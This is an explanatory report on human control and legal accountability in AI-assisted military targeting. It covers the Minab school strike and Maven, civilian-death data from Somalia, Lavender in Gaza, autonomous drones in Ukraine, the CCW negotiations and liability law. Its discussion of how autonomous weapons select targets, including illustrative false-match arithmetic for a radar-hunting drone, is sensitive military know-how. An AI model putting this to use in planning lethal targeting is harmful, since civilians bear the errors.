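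Human approval is weak evidence of control. From what has been reported, US forces would have fired the same missiles at the building whether it held sailors or six-year-olds. The whole process, including the people in it, therefore failed the tracking condition for meaningful human control. The tracing condition may be easier to meet. If CNN's sources are right, particular commanders knew that the intelligence was old and accepted the risk, so there is no gap in moral responsibility.

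### After the strike

Damage assessment is the step where a military can learn from its mistakes. Cohen reports that the first two stages of the standard assessment indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace it.

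That investigation can become the basis for disciplinary action, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version in April. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, although the information might have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes.

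Central Command has changed its targeting procedures, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or a civilian use. Analysts also draw on more public information about civilian activity, and staff follow stricter procedures for rechecking planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions have already caught some anomalies.

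These changes address the analysts' problem, but Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false entry it flags stays there until a person removes it. The reported changes also don't include rebuilding the civilian-harm teams or requiring commanders to justify overriding a warning. If commanders did ignore alerts for the sake of speed, the lack of that requirement is serious.

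### What happened when Maven came to Somalia

Airwars tried to find out whether software like Maven generally makes attacks safer or more dangerous by looking at an earlier war, since one strike isn't enough to tell. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) builds on reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that the US military introduced Maven's AI to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The AI used computer vision models, trained on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, to detect people and vehicles in drone footage.

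Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
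| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be chance, because the first period had only 64 strikes.

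The data can't show that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths, though readers might conclude that it did from the headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That could explain both the extra strikes and the rise in deaths. Maven might also have led to more strikes by finding more targets, or it might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

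To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same place and under the same rules. They can't, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is fair, and it is a reasonable answer to anyone who claims the software has already made targeting more precise.

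### Lavender and the Gospel

The evidence from Iran and Somalia doesn't show how long a reviewer typically spent on a target, but some Israeli officers have described this firsthand for the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, which the same outlets had described in November 2023, recommends buildings as targets instead of people.

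One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not two errors that the officers said Lavender made: marking policemen whose phone records resembled a fighter's, and marking men who had the same name as a fighter.

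The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred of its selections. After that check, the army approved its wide use. If the sample was 300 people, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7% to 14%. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone Lavender had marked. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant, and officers said the system's operators sometimes used a broad definition.

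The Israeli military denied that it used any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides could be describing the same software, since a database can contain a score, but they disagree about whether analysts examined each target independently, as ordered. The military hasn't published review times or the share of recommendations that analysts rejected, which could help settle this.

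Later reporting supports other parts of the officers' account. They had told Abraham that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war had allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, and that the military often used a crude statistical model to estimate how many civilians were nearby. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said that its methods followed the law. None of this reporting confirms the 20-second reviews or the 10% error rate, which still rest on the testimony of a few anonymous officers.

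These accounts also show that a slower review would not have solved everything. Suppose an analyst spends an hour confirming that a man is a junior militant. If the rules then allow a commander to kill 20 civilians along with him, the analyst's care protects only people the system misidentified.

### Would better software have saved them?

People make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Supporters of targeting software argue that it can take in far more information than a human staff and does not get tired.

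In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes a smaller mistake of his own. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

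Ramos concedes that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision, at least in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He thinks telling these apart takes judgement about intentions and context, whereas AI only compares inputs with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude, where fewer things could cause a machine to make errors.

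The argument for more information fits Minab well. The facts that would have saved the school were on the public internet and in an analyst's notes, and software could have brought them together. Palantir added such features soon after the strike, which suggests it could have built them earlier if the Pentagon had asked. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for these features in AI tools and so don't get them.

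More information can also produce more targets. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not tell from that who was inside.

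Software doesn't remove fatigue if a tired person still has to approve its results, and a system that supplies more targets an hour gives that person more to approve. A fair test of the software would compare civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without it. Lewis argues that a military can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of the operations that use them.

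Ramos's rule that AI should inform people and not decide for them is sensible, but the US military already had that rule on paper when it attacked Minab. The rule protects civilians only if the person deciding has something to compare with the software's answer, enough time to compare them, and permission to say no. Ramos had permission to say no, but he had nothing to compare with the software's answer because everything he heard supported the same conclusion.

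He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could also explain his choice, because he had made one decision about one place and knew whose reports he had believed. An officer who approved a hundred targets on 28 February could accept responsibility just as readily, but would probably struggle to explain why any particular building was listed as a barracks.

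## What human control do states require of weapons that choose their own targets?

At Minab, people had put the school on a target list, and a person probably approved the strike. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, so nobody approves the particular target. People still choose the weapon, the place and the time, and states disagree about how tightly those choices must restrict the weapon.

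### Two attacks without an operator

In 2024, ten drones dived into a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. The attack, which became public in 2026, was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Somebody chose the area, and software identified the targets inside it. This account relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He has a commercial interest in making the technology sound effective. If he is right, the area was almost the only limit on the attack. That limit would not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and attacking them is unlawful.

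In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with an Nvidia chip that anyone can buy. AInauten's *The three words that will decide whether robots can kill people* notes that only one side in the war analysed the wreckage, so the account is hard to verify.

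The drone in Zaporizhzhia hit something else on the way to its target, so it probably did not select its victims. A stricter list of permitted targets would not have saved them, but a route away from buildings might have, and not flying an experimental drone over a city would have.

### Limits set before launch

A commander who cannot intervene after launch can still limit the types of target a weapon may attack, the area it may search, how long it may operate and how many times it may strike. She can also require a way to deactivate it. These limits make up most of the weapon's mandate.

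Consider again the drone that hunts for air-defence radars across 100 square kilometres. Suppose that each square kilometre contains on average 0.5 objects that resemble a radar, such as a lorry carrying a satellite dish, and that the drone mistakes 2% of them for the real thing. The expected number of false matches is

density × area × false-match rate = 0.5 × 100 × 0.02 = 1

In an area of 10 square kilometres, the expected number of false matches is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match falls from about 64% to about 10%.

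The smaller area also contains fewer radars. If four radars are scattered evenly over the 100 square kilometres and the drone recognises all of them, it finds four real targets for each false one. The ratio is the same in a randomly chosen tenth of the area. The commander can improve the ratio only if she knows something about where the radars are. If two of them are in a particular 10 square kilometres, the ratio there is twenty to one.

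A cap on the number of strikes reduces the expected number of mistaken strikes, but not the chance that any one strike is a mistake. Suppose the drone would find five matches, one of them false, and she allows it two strikes. The expected number of mistaken strikes falls from 1 to 0.4. A time limit helps because fewer new look-alikes can enter the area during a shorter mission. If ten drive in every hour, a two-hour mission adds 20 objects and another 0.4 expected false matches.

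These figures are illustrative. A false-match rate from a test range may not hold in dust, or against an enemy who builds decoys. Errors also tend to cluster, since a drone that mistakes one model of lorry for a radar will probably mistake every lorry of that model. The sum also leaves out families camped beside a real radar, because the drone has matched its target correctly, and accidents on the way to the target, like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

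### The Geneva text of December 2025

States have discussed limits on these weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), records provisional agreement, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

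Its central clause holds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. States "should" ensure this through five measures, among others:

- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
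- The people responsible for using it can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
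- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

None of this requires a person to approve each strike, or even to watch. The radar drone could satisfy all five measures if its commander fixed the target type, the area, the two hours and a maximum of two strikes, and if a timer ended the mission. The words "and/or" matter because a timer still works after jamming has cut the link, when an off switch is useless. But the timer would not protect families who arrived before it ran out. Their safety would depend on how seriously the commander took the duty to anticipate effects.

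The draft also calls for human judgement and control across the weapon's life cycle. States should test the weapon in realistic conditions, train the people in the chain of command, make sure they understand its limitations, and reduce automation bias. A section on accountability adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and it requires states to have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. These provisions come fairly close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control, since they are meant to ensure that the same people understand the weapon and are responsible for it.

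The draft would have done little for the children at Minab, because it covers only autonomous weapons and Maven is a decision-support system. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that policymakers have paid increasing attention to the wider military use of AI since 2023, in the UN General Assembly and Security Council and at a series of summits on responsible military AI.

### What the experts' final report left out

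The experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, at the end of their early September 2026 session. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation into the negotiations. Over roughly 15 hours behind closed doors, American and Russian diplomats removed one safeguard after another. Each country brought about ten lawyers, a team nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

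Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article, gives a detailed list of the deletions, and Human Rights Watch (2026) adds several more. Set against the December text, the main changes are these:

| December 2025 text | Final report of September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Compliance with IHL only |
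| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires | Cut |
| Limits on the number of engagements | Cut |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Cut |
| Use only against military objects | Cut before the September session |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Cut |
| Legal review after significant modifications | Cut |
| No manufacture, purchase or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Cut |
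| Rules also apply to design and development | Cut |

Delegations fought over the seemingly trivial reordering in the first row. Pakistan had proposed a distinction between human judgement and human control in 2025. Human judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control means being able to act on the answers, by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. By this distinction, an officer who approves a target every twenty seconds has control without exercising judgement. A commander whose drone has lost its link may have judged carefully, but she can now control it only through the limits she set earlier.

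If "human" qualifies only "judgement", the wording might allow a machine to exercise the control. Portugal and Pakistan raised this objection, and Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". In a United Nations transcript, another delegation wanted to keep human control in the text because it helps determine who is legally responsible for a violation. The new wording doesn't have to be read as allowing machine control, and Russia itself says human control is important for complying with IHL. But a state that wanted to hand over more control to machines could now cite the word order as justification.

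The deleted ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit drew contradictory objections. The United States thought it duplicated another clause, which already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Israel thought it went further than IHL, which requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, and said surprises are common in battle. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the drafts without objection and fully reflected existing duties. If Austria is right, states still have those duties but have lost a clear statement of how the duties apply to a machine.

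Drafts from the summer of 2026 had also required people to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what the weapons do, but those terms were later dropped. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, so a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey objected that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, which seems the better argument, since even the tracking condition doesn't require perfection. Traceability would also help after an incident like Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had only the wreckage.

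### Which weapons count?

The final report does add an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded equipment that a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new wording might include sensors and analytical software merely because they could feed into an autonomous attack. States might then have to put such equipment through the legal review required for new weapons, and Sari doubts that this was clearly the intention.

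The group's description of these weapons may leave out some that nobody can call back. Before the group adopted the report, its chair explained how he understood the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon counts if people give it a category of target and it determines which objects in that category to attack. Its status is different if people have determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of vehicles. The radar drone therefore counts, because "any military radar in this area" is a category. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators selected a category, but if they had picked out those particular tanks, the drone might fall outside the description, even though nobody could have called it back.

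### Is the existing law enough?

The arguments about wording reflect a disagreement about whether autonomous weapons need new law. Russia thinks they don't. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies fully, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that these weapons could even reduce harm. He accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

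The United States prefers voluntary norms. At the same meeting, its delegate praised the report's account of "control and human judgment" and asked for a mandate of several years to work out how existing rules apply, with states exchanging information about their practice. This position is more constructive than Russia's, and the delegate listed legitimate questions, such as when to review a modified weapon. But negotiators could have answered that question in the final report by keeping the clause on modifications.

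Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the report creates no new obligations and should not lead to a binding treaty. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out many of the detailed rules on attacks, and it did not want to accept those rules indirectly. Turkey also insisted that "control and human judgement" does not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that nothing in the report requires companies to share source code or training data. India wanted to avoid stigmatising a technology with legitimate uses.

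Supporters of a treaty argue that states wrote the laws of war for human decisions and that general duties leave too much room for interpretation. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol to the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 CCW parties in favour of negotiations, a majority. By the middle of the November conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gave a higher figure, but it included states that were only open to negotiating.

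In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes two treaty rules that go beyond existing law. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces or criminals would acquire them too. The other would restore the restriction that autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may no longer be a military target by the time a weapon strikes it.

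These two rules would have treated the Ukrainian cases differently. A ban on targeting people would have prohibited the Bakhmut attack if the software was looking for soldiers. The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia were probably not military by nature, so the second rule would have prohibited launching the drone. The rules would not affect the radar drone, because it already attacks only military radars.

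The case for new law is strongest where existing law depends on a judgement that nobody is making when the weapon selects a target. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to verify targets and take precautions, and a commander can do some of this before launch. But the law sets no numerical limits on a mission's area or duration, and two commanders could in good faith choose very different ones. A treaty would probably contain few such numbers either, since a reasonable limit for the open sea would be reckless in a city. It could at least require commanders to set limits and record them.

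### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had drafted a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority backed the idea early in the week.

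Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed wording was weakened. On Friday afternoon, the parties were discussing a "framework protocol". By early Saturday, that had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

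Under the mandate that remained, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots thought the decision would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

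The change of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule, which would have let Russia or the United States block the finished protocol in 2028 even under a mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to work outside the CCW. The treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 both came from talks outside it, and neither the United States nor Russia joined them. South Africa supports binding rules but wants to keep the talks inside the CCW, because a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out two of the states most likely to use them.

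### The American directive

States have not yet agreed on binding rules, so much of the detail about human control is in national policy. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its main rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". US officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgement about the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon.

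Most of the directive's requirements apply before a mission. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive also requires a weapon to break off or request input if it can't finish within the intended time and area, a rule that resembles the Geneva draft's limits on duration and area.

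By late September, the U.S. government had not published the new version of its directive that President Trump ordered in June 2026, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Citing The Washington Post, Tan adds that several provisions of the existing directive resemble the ones that negotiators had just deleted in Geneva. American diplomats were therefore removing from an international text rules similar to ones their own armed forces still had to follow. The government may not have wanted to endorse abroad a policy it was rewriting, but this is an inference and not the reason its delegates gave.

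A directive also gives outsiders little protection. The Pentagon can amend it without asking Congress, and a family in another country can't enforce it.

### Can a supplier insist on human control?

A company that sells AI to an army might try to set limits itself. In early 2026, Anthropic, whose model Claude works with Maven, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a contractor shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

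The government relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic brought separate cases in California and Washington. Anthropic could win one and lose the other without the rulings contradicting each other, because each case concerns whether officials used a particular power lawfully. Neither case requires a court to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

Engineers at the company may know better than a general how often the model fails, and nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. But voters can't remove a company's directors, and an army that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another. Anthropic's condition also covered only fully autonomous weapons, so it did not rule out the use of Claude with Maven in Iran, where people approved the strikes.

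### Nuclear weapons

States have gone furthest in promising human control over nuclear weapons, though only in political statements. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Denise Garcia, a member of an international commission on military AI, wants a binding ban on using AI in such decisions.

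The 2022 statement is stronger because it covers the information that leaders receive as well as the decision. The Soviet officer Petrov could doubt the 1983 missile warning partly because he understood how the warning system might fail. If an AI system had combined the sensor data and presented a confident conclusion, a human would still have made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but with much less reason to question the warning.

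## Who can be held to account in law for an unlawful strike?

A rule that a human must make the decision does not guarantee that a court can hold that human to account. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike can be unlawful even if the person who ordered it committed no crime. An army can break the law through carelessness, but a person usually commits a war crime only if they knew what they were doing or at least knew the risk. A claim for compensation is separate and would normally be made against a state or a company.

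### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians as far as feasible, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the treaty. But Orenstein's analysis of the Minab strike for the legal site Just Security, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), treats Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

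What is feasible depends on the situation and on the time and resources available. A platoon under fire can check far less than a staff that compiles a target list over years. Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer, argues that planners at least need reasonably current data. He finds it hard to see how a years-old record of a fixed building could meet the standard when satellites could easily observe the area.

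Article 57 doesn't forbid an officer to rely on a machine, any more than on a scout, but accepting a recommendation doesn't verify it. She needs to know which records the software used, how old they are and how often it is wrong about targets of that kind. She also needs independent evidence, such as a recent image, to check its answer against. With an autonomous weapon, she must do as much of this as she can before launch and rely on the weapon's sensors for the rest.

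Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, argues that officers can breach the duty when they set up the software. If they feed it outdated data, or don't configure it to flag such data, they fail to take a feasible precaution. Bo writes that targeting systems of this kind include functions for flagging old data. Later reports suggest that the Maven software gained at least some of its checks only after the strike on Minab. If so, the mistake may have been using Maven without finding out what it checked.

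Speed makes the standard harder to apply. An army that plans 1,000 strikes in a day has less time for each, so fewer checks seem feasible. But an attacker should not be able to reduce its legal duties by attacking faster. Surprise can have military value, and commanders may consider it, but planners can check a fixed building weeks before a war starts.

### What the commander must have known

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian buildings. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted "aware" to mean virtually certain. A commander who sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks therefore lacks the required intent, even if she was careless.

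Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough to convict someone of a war crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute seems to exclude it. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. Customary law also recognises a crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which the Rome Statute does not list separately. A commander's conviction might therefore depend on which court hears the case.

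Orenstein thinks dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, is a more realistic charge. A prosecutor has to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the service member meant to hit a civilian building.

Suppose four officers each approve a strike on a building that turns out to be a school.

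| What the officer knew | Guilty under Article 30? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? | Guilty of dereliction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She knew it was a school | Yes | Yes | Yes, besides graver charges |
| She knew that the file was old and could be wrong, and did not check | Probably not | Probably, if the risk was serious and unjustified | Yes, if checking was her duty |
| She never noticed that the file was old | No | No | Yes, if she should have noticed |
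| She checked a recent image and reasonably saw a barracks | No | No | No |

### When nobody sees the target

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that existing law can handle autonomous weapons because people still decide to program and deploy them. A commander who releases a weapon where she knows it cannot tell civilians from soldiers is responsible for that choice, even though she doesn't select the victims.

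Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees, arguing that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but the operators of a jammed drone have only chosen a category of target and never see what it hits. "Who intended those deaths?" he asks about the three civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia. He adds that nobody can check afterwards what such a drone detected.

The lack of records is a problem of proof, and it may be smaller than he suggests. Much of the evidence of what a commander knew, including the mandate, the test reports and the surveillance pictures, exists before launch, so jamming does not erase it. An onboard recorder would help with the rest if investigators could recover it.

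Better records won't help if the commander did not know. If she took every reasonable precaution, as the commander did over the salt flat, she has committed no crime, and it is hard to see why she should be punished. If she knew there was a serious risk to civilians and launched without a good reason, she may escape liability under Article 30. Schmitt is right that this problem is not unique to autonomous weapons, since an officer firing artillery could escape in the same way. But it will probably matter more with autonomous weapons, because a commander who decides hours ahead about targets she has never seen will more often know of a risk to civilians than be certain of harm.

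A commander who approves many targets can be virtually certain that the campaign will hit a civilian site, even if she is 99% sure that each target is lawful. If she approves 1,000 targets and each has an independent 1% chance of being civilian, she should expect about ten civilian sites among them, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. If a court looks only at what she knew about each strike, it can't convict her for hitting any of the civilian sites.

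### Why a machine is not a subordinate

A superior can be guilty of crimes that other people commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or report them for prosecution. The crimes must also result from her failure to control those forces properly.

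"Should have known" is a much easier test for prosecutors to meet than Article 30. Orenstein describes a test stricter than "should have known", under which the superior must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. But the statute applies that test only to civilian superiors, such as a defence minister.

Command responsibility requires someone other than the commander to have committed a crime. A drone can't commit one because it is not a person and has no intent, so a commander can't be convicted under this doctrine on the ground that she should have known what the drone would do. If an operator deliberately sends a drone into a crowded market, his commander may be liable for failing to stop him. If the drone makes the same attack because of a software error, no subordinate has committed a crime, and a court has to judge the commander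 on her own decision to use the drone.

The same limit applies to decision-support systems. If every analyst made an honest mistake, their general cannot be guilty under Article 28, however badly she ran the headquarters. Lawmakers could create an offence of negligently fielding a dangerous weapon, but it would be separate from command responsibility.

### The state

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders, and owes full reparation for any breach of international law. It can't avoid this responsibility by blaming the software, because its forces chose to use it.

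Victims still have to show a breach. Orenstein describes the duty to attack only military targets as objective, so that a school remains an unlawful target whatever the attacker believed. But he notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as sufficient, so a mistake made on that basis creates no duty to pay under the American view. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target is a breach on either view.

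Finding a court that can hear a claim against a state is harder. States are generally immune from lawsuits in each other's courts, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed in 2012 that this holds even for serious violations of the law of war. The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States there after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relying partly on a 1955 friendship treaty that the United States has since ended. The two states settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

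### The manufacturer

In ordinary life, someone injured by a defective product can often sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. Military products are different, at least in the United States. In 1988, the Supreme Court considered the case of a Marine who drowned because he could not escape from a crashed helicopter. It held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

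- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Victims of combat may also be unable to sue the government or its contractors. Relatives of people on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the rule protecting the government from claims over combat also blocked the claims against the companies. The extent of this protection has been disputed in later cases, especially when a contractor has broken the military's own instructions.

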